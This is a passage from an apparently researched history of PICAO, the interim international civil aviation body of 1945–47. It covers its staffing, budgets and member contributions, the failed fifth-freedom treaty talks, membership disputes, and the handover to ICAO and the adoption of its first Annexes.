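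The member states had the opposite worry, that if PICAO hired too many permanent staff, ICAO might inherit people it did not need. In Resolution XLIII, the Assembly reasoned that the organization might need its largest staff in its early years and could perhaps manage with fewer later. It asked the Council to be cautious about permanent hiring until the Council could estimate the long-term need accurately, and meanwhile to ask governments to lend suitable officials for limited periods.

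Secondment suited a temporary body because officials on loan could return to their national posts if PICAO closed, and PICAO gained experienced people without having to offer them permanent jobs. But governments could only lend people they could spare, which favoured countries with large aviation administrations. Seconded officials also had a reason to please their home governments, which would employ them again. They would take any experience gained in Montreal back with them, which helped those governments more than the Secretariat.

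The staff grew by another 110 in about a year after the resolution, so the Assembly's forecast of falling numbers was wrong, at least at first. ICAO's totals do not separate permanent from seconded staff, so the growth does not prove that the Council ignored the request for caution.

The Assembly wanted "broad representation" of nationalities but did not give each country a quota. Under Resolution XLI, PICAO was to recruit in reasonable proportion to each state's ability to supply qualified people. This protected technical quality, but a country with few aviation specialists could expect few posts. Resolution XLIV offered a partial remedy. In it, the Assembly asked the Council to develop limited-term training posts for people sponsored by member states, who would learn how PICAO worked and then spread that knowledge. The Council was to try the scheme over the coming year, as far as the size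 of the regular staff allowed.

The Council kept considerable control over appointments. Under Resolution XLII, it appointed the President and the Secretary General. The Secretary General appointed everyone else, subject to approval by the Council or the President under the policy of August 1945. National governments could therefore influence appointments through their representatives on the Council, but they did not fill posts directly.

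The staff rules had gaps that mattered to people who had moved abroad. In Resolution XL, the Assembly asked the Council to consider amendments that would:

- allow an extra payment to new employees who had to keep a second household during probation;
- set definite periods of sick leave, with and without pay, and provide for maternity leave;
- introduce a five-day week, if this proved practicable;
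- register each employee's home address, which determined the travel allowance for a holiday at home every two years.

PICAO lasted only 22 months, too short for any employee to complete two years' service, so its rules on home leave made sense only if a successor took over the staff. Pensions took longer to settle. The list of papers in ICAO's *1st Session of the Assembly* shows that in May 1947 delegates were still discussing retirement and disability pensions and the rules of a staff savings fund.

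### Deductions in place of income tax

Some employees owed their own governments income tax on their PICAO salaries and others did not, so two people in the same job could take home different amounts. PICAO evened this out by deducting money from the pay of staff who owed no national tax. If two officials each earned $5,000 and one owed $800 in tax at home, PICAO would deduct about $800 from the other's salary, leaving each with about $4,200.

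Nobody had finally determined what tax the staff owed to their own governments or to Canada. PICAO could deduct part of an employee's salary, and a government could later tax the same income. Resolution XXXIX therefore kept the deductions in a separate fund until the tax position was clear. After that, PICAO was to use the money for the benefit of employees generally.

The Assembly also barred PICAO from using the deductions to reduce its budget in 1945–46 or 1946–47. Without this rule, member states could have used money taken from the staff to lower their contributions. The system was meant to support good relations with employees, and it would have been unlikely to do so if they had seen it as a pay cut. The tax question was still on the agenda when ICAO held its first Assembly.

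### The budgets

The Interim Council could authorize PICAO's spending, but the Assembly had to approve the annual budget. The Assembly did not meet until May 1946, so for more than nine months the Council spent money under financial rules it had written itself. The Assembly approved the 1945–46 budget late in that financial year, together with the estimates for 1946–47. It also adopted more permanent financial regulations and authorized the appointment of Price Waterhouse as independent auditors.

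David Wilson, New Zealand's High Commissioner in Canada, chaired the sub-commission that examined the figures. The New Zealand Delegation reported a general view that PICAO had been run efficiently and that there was nothing to object to in its spending. Wilson's group went through the second budget item by item, but recognized that under the circumstances it was "impossible to do more than guess" at the likely cost, so the group left a large reserve for contingencies.

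PICAO spent US$1,904,988 in the 1946–47 financial year, according to the United Nations' *Information Annex IV to Budget Estimates for the Financial Year 1949* (1948), which lists the amount under ICAO. The total includes ICAO's first weeks, because PICAO ended before the financial year did. It was about half of what the ILO spent in 1947. If PICAO averaged around 190 staff over the year, it spent roughly $10,000 per person, including rent, travel, printing and meetings as well as pay. ICAO's budget for 1947–48 was $2,625,000.

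The New Zealand print of the Assembly's resolutions leaves out the annexes with the approved totals for both years, but New Zealand's contribution gives an idea of how much larger the second budget was.

### Units and complaints

PICAO divided its costs among member states by units, with each state's share of the budget equal to its number of units divided by the total for all members. New Zealand had five units in 1945–46, and the first proposal for 1946–47 would have kept it at five.

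Wilson had instructions to object to New Zealand's contribution, which his government considered too high compared with what some other countries paid. Several other governments also complained that PICAO was overcharging them, and the Assembly recorded their argument as one about capacity to pay. After long discussions and private talks with other delegates, Wilson got New Zealand's allocation reduced to three units. His position as chairman of the finance sub-commission may have helped.

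New Zealand's assessment fell from five units to three, a cut of 40 per cent, yet the delegation expected the country to pay "not a great deal less" than the year before. The price of a unit must therefore have risen sharply. If New Zealand's bill fell by a tenth, for example, each unit cost 50 per cent more. More states had joined, so the total number of units had grown, and the budget must have risen by an even larger percentage than the price of a unit.

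Other states took on some of the cost, most notably the United States, whose allocation rose by 50 per cent. A few countries asked to pay more because they thought a low contribution harmed their prestige. A larger contribution brought no extra votes in the Assembly, so they stood to gain mainly prestige.

The Assembly did not reopen the shares for 1945–46. States whose units had gone up might have struggled to get extra money for a past year through their national budget procedures. A state that still felt overcharged could ask the Council for a reduction, but the money could come only from savings in that year's budget. The New Zealand delegates were satisfied with the new allocation and advised their government not to apply.

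### Unpaid contributions

Some states had not paid anything by the time of the Assembly. PICAO had already taken on what Resolution XXXVIII called "substantial obligations" on behalf of its members, and the Assembly urged these states to pay in full at once. The Assembly could have threatened to suspend their votes, but the resolution did not mention this. Some delays may have been procedural, since a few governments needed authority at home before they could pay.

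Late payment is awkward for any organization that spends mainly on salaries and rent, which fall due whether or not members have paid. PICAO could cover its bills for a time from a cash reserve, called the working capital fund, but the states that paid promptly were in effect lending money to those that did not.

In May 1947, ICAO's first Assembly still had to decide what to do about PICAO members that had not paid what they owed. It also discussed payment in Canadian dollars. By then the debts were harder to collect, because a state that had joined PICAO but had not ratified the Convention was not a member of ICAO, so ICAO could not penalize it by suspending its vote.

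### What the budget left out

The $1.9 million covered only PICAO's central office, not the salaries of the national experts who did most of the technical drafting or what governments spent on their permanent representatives in Montreal. Even some states outside the Council had appointed such representatives to the Air Navigation and Air Transport committees. Member states had 252 delegates at the Interim Assembly, compared with PICAO's entire staff of 140.

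If PICAO had employed four full-time specialists for each of its twelve technical divisions, at the average cost of about $10,000 each, it would have spent roughly $480,000 more a year, an increase of about a quarter. The experts' time could have been worth more or less than this, since some delegations were large but many experts attended for only a few weeks.

Canada's help was probably small by comparison, but it came when PICAO had no other resources. Without the Preparatory Committee, the Interim Council would have had to write staff rules and a budget before it could hire anyone, and the technical divisions might not have started in September 1945. Canada also gained from its generosity. ICAO records that delegates, in explaining their choice of Montreal as the permanent seat, stressed the hospitality of the federal, provincial and city authorities, along with the city's transport links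 and its closeness to the United Nations.

Lending experts was probably an efficient way to share the work, but it meant the scale of units measured only part of each country's contribution. The United States paid more units than before and also sent far more people, who could shape the rules.

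## What did PICAO fail to achieve?

PICAO did not produce a general treaty on airline traffic rights, and the Soviet Union never joined. Governments openly disagreed over traffic rights and membership. PICAO also received almost none of the airline statistics its members had promised, because most states did not send them, although the statistics caused no comparable dispute.

### The fifth freedom

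Under Article 6 of the Chicago Convention, a scheduled airline needs a country's permission to fly over or into its territory. A general treaty could grant that permission in advance. Without one, governments have to negotiate in pairs. The 44 states at the Interim Assembly formed 946 pairs, although many of these did not need an air service.

Negotiators divide the rights an airline may want into five "freedoms of the air". The examples below are for an American airline.

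| Freedom | What the airline may do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| First | Fly over a country without landing | Cross Ireland on the way to London |
| Second | Land to refuel, but not for traffic | Stop at Shannon |
| Third | Carry traffic from its own country | New York to London |
| Fourth | Carry traffic back to its own country | London to New York |
| Fifth | Carry traffic between two foreign countries | London to Rome, on a flight from New York |

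LegaCarta's *International Air Transport Agreement*, a guide to the 1944 treaty that offered all five, notes that the fifth in particular was "bitterly opposed".

Suppose an American airline flies 40 passengers from New York to London, where 15 get off and 25 continue to Rome. With fifth-freedom rights, the airline can sell the 15 empty seats to people travelling from London to Rome. Without them, the seats stay empty and the flight to Rome may lose money. But British and Italian airlines want those passengers too, and the American airline can afford to undercut them because its aircraft is going to Rome anyway.

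Other countries had reason to worry about American competition. According to an American Bar Association article, Britain had concentrated on fighters and bombers during the war, and its government feared that the United States would quickly dominate the world's air routes because it had a great capacity to build transport aircraft.

### The committee's draft and the Bermuda Agreement

PICAO's Air Transport Committee spent nine months on a draft treaty covering the commercial rights that the Chicago Conference had failed to settle. According to the New Zealand Delegation, the draft was close to something New Zealand might accept when news arrived that Britain and the United States had made a separate deal.

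The two governments had met in Bermuda on 15 January 1946 and signed an agreement on 11 February (*Air services agreement*, 1946). In a statement on 26 February, President Truman called the results "a very important forward step" (Truman Library, 1946).

A later joint statement, in the US State Department's *Circular telegram* (1946), sets out the main principles. Airlines of both countries would have a fair and equal opportunity to compete. The governments would not fix the number of flights in advance or divide the traffic between their airlines by formula, but they would have a way to deal with unjustified increases in flights. Fifth-freedom traffic had to bear some relation to:

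- the traffic between the airline's own country and the countries it served;
- the needs of a long-distance service;
- the needs of the area along the route, after taking local airlines into account.

In the example above, the American airline could probably fill its 15 empty seats, but it would have had trouble justifying a second aircraft that mainly carried people between London and Rome.

After Bermuda, the United States told PICAO that it would reject any general treaty without a large measure of fifth freedom, and would accept an international body only if its powers were advisory. The Air Transport Committee could then agree only to send out its draft as "a basis" for a treaty, rather than "the basis". The changes also lost the draft support from New Zealand and most other states, which thought the final version did too little to protect national airlines.

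The United States had already opposed a strong international authority at Chicago, and Bermuda probably gave it less reason to compromise. Britain had been the main opponent of the American position, but it had now accepted a system without fixed quotas after what Gormly's *Opening and closing doors* calls "hard bargaining". The United States could now hope to get similar terms from smaller countries one at a time.

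### More study, and deadlock in Geneva

The Interim Assembly unanimously declared in Resolution IV that a multilateral agreement was the only solution compatible with the kind of organization created at Chicago, but it also agreed that none was ready to sign. On an American proposal, the delegates held an open discussion of the problems and sent the record to the Air Transport Committee, which was to prepare a new document for the next annual Assembly. Under Resolution XXVIII, the record consisted of an edited transcript and any written comments that states submitted by 30 June 1946, so it contained their differing positions but no decision between them.

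The New Zealand delegates thought PICAO had tried to get a treaty accepted before states had enough experience of post-war flying. They were confident of a satisfactory result at the next Assembly.

The United States then moved further away from a general treaty. On 25 July, less than seven weeks after the Assembly closed, it announced that it would leave the International Air Transport Agreement, the optional 1944 treaty containing all five freedoms. According to the Otago Daily Times' *Chicago Air Agreement* (1946), the State Department said the recent conference had shown that this treaty could not be relied on to establish routes for American airlines. The United States would instead negotiate with countries individually.

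In September, Britain and the United States declared that the Bermuda principles were a sound basis for a general treaty, and that Bermuda-type agreements were the best arrangement until one existed. Both offered to adjust their earlier agreements with other countries to match those principles. The main division was now between these two governments and smaller countries that wanted more protection.

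The Air Transport Committee had a second draft of the treaty ready by March 1947, a few weeks before PICAO ended. ICAO's first Assembly considered it in May. ICAO's list of papers for the economic commission records ten meetings between 8 and 24 May and shows that 18 delegations submitted statements, amendments or draft resolutions. France proposed an entirely new chapter on capacity, meaning how many flights and seats airlines could offer. The Assembly did not adopt a treaty, but it appointed a special commission to continue the work.

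Thirty countries met in Geneva that November and narrowly voted to let countries along a long-distance route bar foreign airlines from picking up or setting down intermediate passengers. The Wanganui Chronicle's *Air Rights Treaty* (1947) attributed the result to a "sudden rally of the small air Powers", including Australia, New Zealand, India and Canada. The next day, Britain and the United States said they could not accept the decision because it would severely handicap long-distance airlines.

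For those two governments, the Geneva text would have been worse than no general treaty, because it let any country withhold the fifth freedom. Under separate agreements, the two governments could try to obtain that freedom from each country. New Zealand's government, by contrast, did not want to grant any commercial rights unless an international body had real power to keep competition orderly.

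ICAO continued to study the subject in 1948, but governments kept making bilateral agreements. Thomas's *International Economic Regulation of Air Transport II* explains that they turned to these because they had failed to adopt a general treaty. States still negotiate traffic rights this way. *Liberalisation of International Civil Aviation* notes that in 2013 ICAO's 38th Assembly asked its Council for a long-term vision for opening up the market.

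### A proposal for internationally owned airlines

New Zealand and Australia, supported by France and Afghanistan, had proposed a plan for international ownership that would have removed competition between national airlines on the main long-distance routes. The Chicago Conference rejected it.

David Wilson, the head of New Zealand's delegation, told the Interim Assembly that his government still believed in international ownership but had not come to Montreal expecting progress on it. Sir Donald Banks, who led the British delegation, unexpectedly supported him. Banks said his government regarded international ownership as the most effective way to develop the main routes in an orderly manner, but would prefer a multilateral treaty until enough other countries agreed. The Belgian delegation made a similar statement.

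The New Zealand delegates called Britain the first major state to support the idea officially, even though their report names France as a supporter at Chicago. They also counted the promise of further study as "marked progress". But Britain's statement committed it to very little. Britain had already signed the Bermuda Agreement, which relied on competing national airlines, and in September it recommended its principles to everyone else.

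The plan had little chance without the United States, which had the strongest airlines and would not even accept an international body with power to regulate airlines. ICAO's first Assembly debated the plan again, and in 1948 New Zealand persuaded the second Assembly to order more reports on the legal, economic and administrative problems. Meanwhile, Britain, Australia and New Zealand carried out a small version of the plan, jointly running air services across the Tasman Sea and the Pacific.

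### The missing statistics

PICAO sent its members statistical forms on 30 November 1945 and asked for data from January 1946 onwards. Members were bound by treaty to have their airlines file such figures, but the Assembly found in Resolution VIII that the response had been "negligible".

The New Zealand delegates blamed the war, since many airlines had only recently resumed flying and did not yet have enough reliable data. This explanation is reasonable for much of Europe, but less so for the United States, whose airlines were flying extensively in early 1946.

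The forms were also part of the problem. The Assembly said they needed further study to make them more useful and easier to fill in, and that PICAO should consult the airlines. It also asked the Council to clarify the term "International Air Service". On a flight from New York to London with a stop in Boston, for example, an airline might not have known whether to count passengers who travelled only as far as Boston.

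The Assembly asked states to send whatever they had as soon as possible, even if incomplete, and to suggest improvements before 1 August 1946. It wanted better forms before 1947. In May 1947, ICAO's first Assembly still had papers before it on the 1946 forms and on how to develop new ones.

Members did much better at filing their aviation agreements. The *Interim Agreement on International Civil Aviation* required the Council to register contracts and agreements on routes, landing rights, airport facilities and other international aviation matters, and to keep them open for members to inspect. The New Zealand delegates reported that member states had "played their full part" in sending copies. In Resolution IX the Assembly asked the Council to consider cutting the list of documents to the minimum needed to keep agreements open.

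Governments probably filed agreements more reliably than statistics because agreements took less work. The two duties were about equally firm, so legal wording does not explain the difference. A government that had signed an agreement already had the text and needed to send it only once. To file statistics, it had to collect figures from its airlines, fit them to PICAO's categories and repeat the work each period. Airlines may also have hesitated to show competitors their finances, and a state gained little from filing its own figures unless others filed theirs.

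The lack of statistics made the dispute over traffic rights harder to settle. Small countries feared that foreign airlines would take their passengers, and the large aviation powers said their long routes would suffer without intermediate traffic. Good figures could have shown how many passengers were at stake on each route, though they would not have removed the conflict of interest.

### The Soviet Union's empty seat

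PICAO brought in most of the large states that had stayed out of ICAN, but not the Soviet Union. By May 1946 the Soviet government had sent nobody to the Assembly or to the Council, where a seat was reserved for it.

The Interim Assembly's votes on this seat were close. The United States, Canada and the South American states wanted to fill it, while Britain, Australia, New Zealand and most European states wanted to keep it for the Soviet Union. ICAO's postal history calls the seat the only hotly discussed item at the Assembly, which is an exaggeration given the arguments over traffic rights.

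A sub-commission voted very narrowly to recommend leaving the seat open. The full commission rejected that recommendation by 15 votes to 14, and the Assembly then voted 20 to 18 to fill the seat.

Supporters of filling the seat could point to the Interim Agreement, under which the Assembly was to fill any Council vacancy at its next meeting. They also argued that the Soviet Union had had plenty of time to show interest. But PICAO had never directly asked the Soviet government whether it wanted the seat.

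Choosing a country was much easier. In a secret ballot, Ireland received 32 votes, Argentina 6 and South Africa 1. According to ICAO, Ireland won largely because of its contribution to the Dublin regional meeting. The FAA's short history wrongly says that the Council chose Ireland.

Filling the seat probably did not keep the Soviet Union out. In 1944 the Soviet government had publicly objected to attending the Chicago Conference with Switzerland, Portugal and Spain, and all three were PICAO members by the time of the Assembly. Leaving the seat empty would not have met that objection. The Interim Council also had less than a year left, after which ICAO elected a new one. The Soviet Union deposited its notice of adherence to the Chicago Convention on 15 October 1970, more than 24 years after the vote.

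### Former enemy states

PICAO needed some cooperation from the countries the Allies had defeated. A plan for air services in the Mediterranean, for instance, would have a large gap without Italy. But many members had been at war with these countries only a year earlier.

Italy asked through its ambassador in Washington to send observers to the Interim Assembly. The Assembly agreed in Resolution II, and one Italian attended. In Resolution XVII, the Assembly let the Council invite former enemy states to regional meetings without voting rights, the same terms that applied to technical divisions. Invitations to countries under Allied military government had to go to the military authorities.

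These countries could therefore take part in technical work before governments were ready to accept them as members. Full membership was harder to obtain because Article 93 of the Chicago Convention requires a four-fifths vote of ICAO's Assembly and the consent of any state that the applicant attacked or invaded during the war.

### Spain and the United Nations

Spain had been neutral in the war and joined PICAO without passing this test. It sent three delegates to the Interim Assembly. Its membership caused trouble with the United Nations, with which PICAO wanted a formal relationship. In Resolution XXI, the Assembly authorized the Council to negotiate one, provided that PICAO kept its autonomy in aviation matters.

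In December 1946 the UN General Assembly recommended excluding General Franco's government from all agencies linked to the United Nations. Two days later it approved an agreement with ICAO, which did not yet exist, on condition that ICAO comply with the Assembly's decisions on Spain. But Spain's ratification brought ICAO into being a few months later.

ICAO's papers for its first Assembly include a statement by the Spanish delegation. The Assembly adopted an amendment that would end a state's membership if the United Nations recommended barring it from agencies like ICAO, but the amendment needed 28 ratifications to take effect. In August 1948 the UN Economic and Social Council was still discussing a report on how ICAO had carried out the resolutions on Spain, according to a United Nations (1948) meeting record.

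By 1950 the United States, which had voted for the ban, wanted to end it. Time's *United Nations Back to Reality* reported the State Department's reasons: 17 UN members still exchanged ambassadors or ministers with Spain, there was no visible alternative to Franco, and Western Europe should not leave Spain permanently isolated. The US State Department's *Editorial Note* records that a General Assembly committee voted 37 to 10, with 12 abstentions, to lift the ban. The full Assembly voted to lift it in November. ICAO's amendment took effect only in 1961, long after the case that prompted it was over.

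### Does technical work succeed because it is unpolitical?

A common explanation for PICAO's mixed record is that governments can cooperate on technical matters because these are not political. Some evidence supports this. *Control of International Air Transport* (1949) contrasts a "respectable amount of technical co-operation" on safety with the failure to put commercial rights under international control. Italy's experts could also attend PICAO's technical meetings when Italian membership was still too controversial.

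But the statistics are a clear counterexample. Filling in a traffic form is among the least political of tasks, yet hardly any government did it. States did reliably file their agreements on routes and landing rights, the subject on which they could not agree. Technical questions could also become political, as the dispute over British and American radio systems showed.

Politics did not always prevent agreement. Britain and the United States settled their dispute over traffic rights in four weeks at Bermuda, although it had nearly wrecked the Chicago Conference, because they could trade concessions that suited their own routes. The thirty governments in Geneva needed one rule for all of them, and any rule that protected small airlines would take traffic from the large ones.

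Each government's potential gains are a better guide to PICAO's results. Every country benefits from a shared rule on right of way, and none can do better by keeping its own. Traffic rights often let one country's airline gain passengers at another's expense, and a strong country could expect better terms by negotiating alone. Every state would have benefited from complete statistics, but each had to do its share of the work first. A shorter reporting form with clear definitions might have solved much of that problem, but it would not have helped governments agree on fifth-freedom traffic rights.

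## How did PICAO become ICAO, and what survived?

ICAO replaced PICAO on 4 April 1947 and took over its staff, officers, working methods and draft rules. Governments first had to agree on when to ratify the Chicago Convention, because many still belonged to the older Paris Convention and did not want the new organization to start without them. PICAO's technical texts changed more than its institutions did. Experts revised them before ICAO's Council adopted the first Annexes in April 1948, and some subjects took much longer.

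### A common date for ratification

Britain, New Zealand and several European countries could not switch quickly from the Paris Convention to the Chicago Convention. They had to denounce the Paris Convention (give formal notice of leaving) when they ratified the Chicago one, and the notice took a year to take effect. Meanwhile, any 26 states could bring the Chicago Convention into force and elect ICAO's first Council, whose members would serve for three years. Britain, which had helped design ICAO, might then have had no seat on the Council.

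These countries therefore wanted everyone to deposit their ratifications on the same day in 1947. According to the New Zealand Delegation, this would "more or less ensure" that Britain and others in its position could join ICAO and accept seats on its Council. The United States strongly opposed this and wanted each state to ratify as soon as it could, whatever the effect on members of the Paris Convention. The United States had less to lose from a quick change because it had never joined that convention, and its own earlier treaty, the Havana Convention, contained no uniform technical rules.

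Both sides had a reasonable case. PICAO could not legally last beyond June 1948, so waiting long for the slowest governments was risky. But ICAN had been weaker without the United States, and an ICAO without Britain and much of Europe would have been weak in a similar way.

Resolution XVIII of the Interim Assembly urged all members to ratify as soon as possible, and asked those that had not yet deposited their ratifications to do so together on 1 March 1947. A government could finish its domestic procedures early and wait until that date to deposit its ratification. Members were also to tell the Interim Council whether they expected to meet the date and when their legislation was ready, and the Council was to pass this on to the other members. A state had little reason to wait for a common date unless it expected other states to keep to it.

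As a second safeguard, the resolution required the Interim Council to consider the importance of "the widest representation of States" on the new Council when choosing the date of ICAO's first Assembly. Even if the Convention came into force unexpectedly early, the Interim Council could give latecomers some time to join before the election.

A minister told the House of Commons on 21 February 1947 that Britain had given notice in May 1946 of its withdrawal from the Paris Convention (Hansard (1947)). The notice would take effect in May 1947 or when the Chicago Convention entered into force for Britain, whichever was later, so Britain would never be without a convention.

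The United States deposited its ratification in August 1946, before the common date, according to Statutes at Large's *Convention between the United States of America and other governments* (1947). Ireland, Sweden and a few others also ratified early, but there were only 18 ratifications by the end of February 1947.

Seven more deposits on 1 March brought the total to 25, one short of the number needed. Modern lists of members show only six for that day because they leave out Czechoslovakia, which no longer exists, but WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, records its ratification. Spain deposited the 26th on 5 March, and the Convention entered into force 30 days later, on 4 April. Some of ICAO's own historical pages mistakenly give 7 April.

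New Zealand, which had supported the common date, missed it by six days. France and the Netherlands were more than three weeks late. The date still had a clear effect. Of the 38 states that had deposited by 4 April, 22 did so in the 37 days from 27 February, according to ICAO's list of parties with Czechoslovakia added.

For states that ratified after Spain, the Convention took effect thirty days after they deposited their ratifications. The Interim Council called the first ICAO Assembly for 6 May, 32 days after the Convention entered into force, which was late enough for 38 states to be parties when it opened. Belgium and Norway deposited their ratifications the day before, so they did not become parties until 4 June, after the Assembly had closed.

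The compromise may have delayed ICAO by some months, but it probably did not delay Britain by much. Eight days before the common date, the Commons was still debating the bill to bring British law into line with the Convention. However, Parliament may have been working to that deadline and could perhaps have moved faster without it.

### Eight weeks without a new Council

According to the Supreme Court E-Library, the Interim Agreement ceased to be in force on 4 April, but ICAO could not have its own Council until its Assembly had met. The new Council first sat on 28 May, 54 days after the Agreement ended.

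PICAO's Assembly had prepared for this gap in Resolution XVIII, which directed the Interim Council, its officers, the Secretariat and PICAO's other organs to continue under their existing rules until ICAO replaced them or decided otherwise. The Interim Council closed its seventh session on 2 April and held an eighth from 29 April to 7 May, when the treaty that created it was no longer in force.

The legal basis for this was somewhat weak. The Interim Assembly drew its powers from the Interim Agreement, so its instructions probably could not bind anyone after that agreement ended. Five of the 21 states on the Interim Council (Belgium, Colombia, El Salvador, Iraq and Norway) were also not yet parties to the Convention. However, Article 46 of the Convention required the Interim Council to summon ICAO's first Assembly as soon as the Convention was in force, so its drafters expected the Interim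 Council to outlive the Interim Agreement, at least for that task. The eighth session had only three meetings, which left little time for anyone to challenge the legal basis.

| Date in 1947 | Step in the handover |
|---|---|
| 2 April | The Interim Council closes its seventh session |
| 3 April | PICAO writes to all its staff about their appointments during the transition |
| 4 April | The Convention enters into force |
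| 29 April | The Interim Council opens its last session |
| 6 May | ICAO's first Assembly opens |
| 7 May | The Assembly elects its President, and the Interim Council's last session ends |
| 27 May | The Assembly closes |
| 28 May | ICAO's Council meets, elects Warner as its President and appoints Roper Secretary General |

Under Resolution XVIII, Warner was to preside over the new Assembly until it chose a President. It chose A. S. Drakeford of Australia, who had been a vice-president of the Interim Assembly. Most of the session dealt with organizing the permanent agency, according to *International Civil Aviation Organization* (1947), a summary in the journal *International Organization*. The Interim Council had prepared for this by drafting an agenda and rules of procedure for the Assembly, the Council and their committees. ICAO credits PICAO with this "very useful work", and with setting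 up the Council's working methods and organizing the Secretariat.

Article VII of the *Interim Agreement on International Civil Aviation* transferred PICAO's records and property to ICAO. The property included rubber stamps, from which someone cut the letter P. A hand-stamp made for PICAO's 1947 regional meeting in Melbourne was used again, without its P, at an ICAO meeting there in 1953. In November 1947, a letter still arrived addressed to the "Provisional" organization.

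PICAO's duties under other treaties had to be dealt with separately. The 1946 agreement on North Atlantic weather ships had made PICAO the coordinator, and ICAO's Council did not formally accept that role until December 1947 (*International Civil Aviation Organization* (1948)). Presumably the Secretariat, which had hardly changed, looked after the scheme in the meantime.

The Air Navigation Committee also outlasted PICAO. The Convention provided for a smaller Air Navigation Commission, but ICAO's Council did not set it up until early 1949, so PICAO's committee structure handled the first five Annexes.

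Members' duty to apply PICAO's recommendations "as rapidly as possible" ended with the Interim Agreement, which had imposed it in Article XIII. Resolution XVIII preserved only PICAO's organs. ICAO adopted no standards until April 1948, and states did not have to implement any of them before 1 January 1949, according to the 1948 New Zealand review on Papers Past. For almost 21 months, no specific treaty duty required states to apply either PICAO's recommendations or ICAO's standards.

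National regulations remained in force, so pilots still had rules to follow. The gap was more serious over the high seas, where the Convention's own rules were supposed to apply, because none existed until Annex 2 took effect in September 1948.

### The end of ICAN

At their last session, in Dublin in October 1946, ICAN's members agreed on how to wind up the commission once the Chicago Convention entered into force. A Committee of Dissolution completed the work by the end of 1947. The dissolution took longer than PICAO's handover because PICAO's treaty had named its successor in advance.

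ICAN's assets went to ICAO, and part of its staff moved to ICAO's European office in Paris. According to ICAO, that office took over ICAN's premises in the Avenue d'Iéna and stayed there until August 1965. In December 1947 ICAO's Council authorized Roper, who had run ICAN's secretariat for 25 years, to take on some responsibilities for the premises and for distributing the assets.

ICAO acknowledges that both it and PICAO also benefited from ICAN's rules, because most nations already accepted and used them. ICAN's 1945 revision had brought its annexes closer to the Chicago drafts. This makes it harder to say how much of ICAO's early work came from PICAO, since a rule that appears in both a PICAO text and an ICAO Annex may be twenty years older than either.

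### From Recommendations to Annexes

PICAO's Recommendations did not automatically become ICAO standards when ICAO replaced PICAO. Experts first revised the texts, and ICAO's Council then had to adopt each Annex.

Much of that revision happened before ICAO existed. PICAO's experts on the rules of the air met for a second time from 3 December 1946 to 6 January 1947, according to *Annex 2*, a page of ICAO's postal history. The licensing experts met from 7 to 25 January, and the airworthiness experts from 20 February to 15 March. At the first two of these meetings, the experts produced the proposals that ICAO's Council later adopted as its first two Annexes.

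The table compares the date the Interim Council approved each text with the date ICAO's Council adopted the corresponding Annex. Member states had the licensing and airworthiness texts by the time of the Interim Assembly, so the Interim Council must have approved them between the end of the experts' first meeting and 5 June 1946, when its fourth session closed. The same reasoning gives the latest possible approval date for the weather and chart texts.

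| Subject | Annex | Interim Council's approval | ICAO Council's adoption | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personnel licensing | 1 | Between 23 January and 5 June 1946 | 14 April 1948 | 22 to 27 |
| Rules of the air | 2 | 25 February 1946 | 15 April 1948 | 26 |
| Meteorology (codes only in the Annex) | 3 | By 5 June 1946 | 1948 | 19 or more |
| Aeronautical charts | 4 | By 5 June 1946 | 1948 | 19 or more |
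| Airworthiness | 8 | Between 13 April and 5 June 1946 | 1 March 1949 | 33 to 35 |
| Air traffic control | 11 | 25 February 1946 | After April 1948, by 1953 | More than 26 |

PICAO's work on licensing and the rules of the air passed most directly into ICAO. Each subject went through one further meeting of experts, and the Council then adopted the result. The wording may have changed, because the experts also had to separate standards from recommended practices. In 1951 the Council completely revised the rules of the air, replacing the text that had come from PICAO's experts.

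The airworthiness rules changed more. In the months after the first meeting, governments and the Secretariat studied its recommendations intensively. The second meeting then gave them "a very thorough review" and amended, expanded and clarified them, according to ICAO's *Annex 8*. A special committee met in Paris that autumn to consider how the rules should allow for temperature, since aircraft need more runway and climb less well in hot air. When ICAO's Council adopted the Annex on 1 March 1949, the airworthiness experts were in another session, where they prepared amendments to it. In 1953 ICAO's Assembly endorsed a fundamental study of the whole airworthiness policy.

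Early approval did not guarantee early adoption. The Interim Council approved PICAO's recommendations on air traffic control on the same day that it approved the rules of the air, according to experimentalaircraft.info's *ICAO Annex 11*, which reproduces part of the Annex's foreword. But air traffic control was not among the five subjects that ICAO adopted in 1948.

The detailed procedures for controllers began as a regional PICAO text and have lasted longer. Experts at the Dublin regional meeting proposed them for the North Atlantic in March 1946, and the Paris meeting revised them for Europe and the Mediterranean a few weeks later. From the third edition they applied worldwide. ICAO added procedures for pilots in 1951, and since 2001 the document has been called *Procedures for Air Navigation Services – Air Traffic Management*. The procedures rank below an Annex, so governments did not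 have to agree on them as standards before controllers could use them.

By 1953 ICAO had fifteen Annexes. Thirteen covered subjects on which PICAO's divisions had written recommendations, including aircraft operations, for which Chicago had supplied no draft. The exceptions were these:

- Annex 5, on units of measurement. PICAO had used units in its other texts and appointed a committee to study them, but it had no division for the subject.
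- Annex 15, on aeronautical information services, which publish the information that crews need about routes and airfields. It had no Chicago draft or PICAO division, and the 1948 New Zealand review did not include it in its list of thirteen technical sets of standards (Papers Past).

Log books had a Chicago draft of their own but no separate Annex by 1953. The four Annexes that ICAO added from 1971 onwards, on the environment, security, dangerous goods and safety management, were not directly based on PICAO's texts.

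### Would ICAO have adopted its first Annexes as early without PICAO?

PICAO's pace gives a rough idea of how long the rules of the air would have taken if PICAO had never existed and ICAO had started work on 4 April 1947 with only the Chicago drafts and governments' comments on them.

The Interim Council approved those rules 264 days after PICAO's first day. At the same speed, ICAO without PICAO's work would have had a text by 24 December 1947, almost four months before it adopted Annex 2. On this assumption, PICAO saved no time. But ICAO did not adopt Annex 2 until 1,044 days after PICAO's first day. If ICAO had needed that long on its own, it would have adopted the Annex in February 1950, 22 months later than it did.

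A delay of around a year seems more realistic than either extreme. The first figure assumes that governments would have accepted binding standards after a single round of drafting, but the experts on licensing, the rules of the air and airworthiness all met again to revise their work. The second includes time that ICAO could probably have saved. The experts on the rules of the air waited 54 weeks between their two meetings, and PICAO had little reason to hurry them, because nobody could adopt an Annex until the Convention was in force.

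It is also uncertain when ICAO would have started without PICAO. Governments would have had no worldwide forum for technical work, so they might have ratified the Chicago Convention sooner. European countries could have managed for a while with ICAN's revised annexes. ICAO could have started from those annexes too, although the United States and others outside ICAN might have objected.

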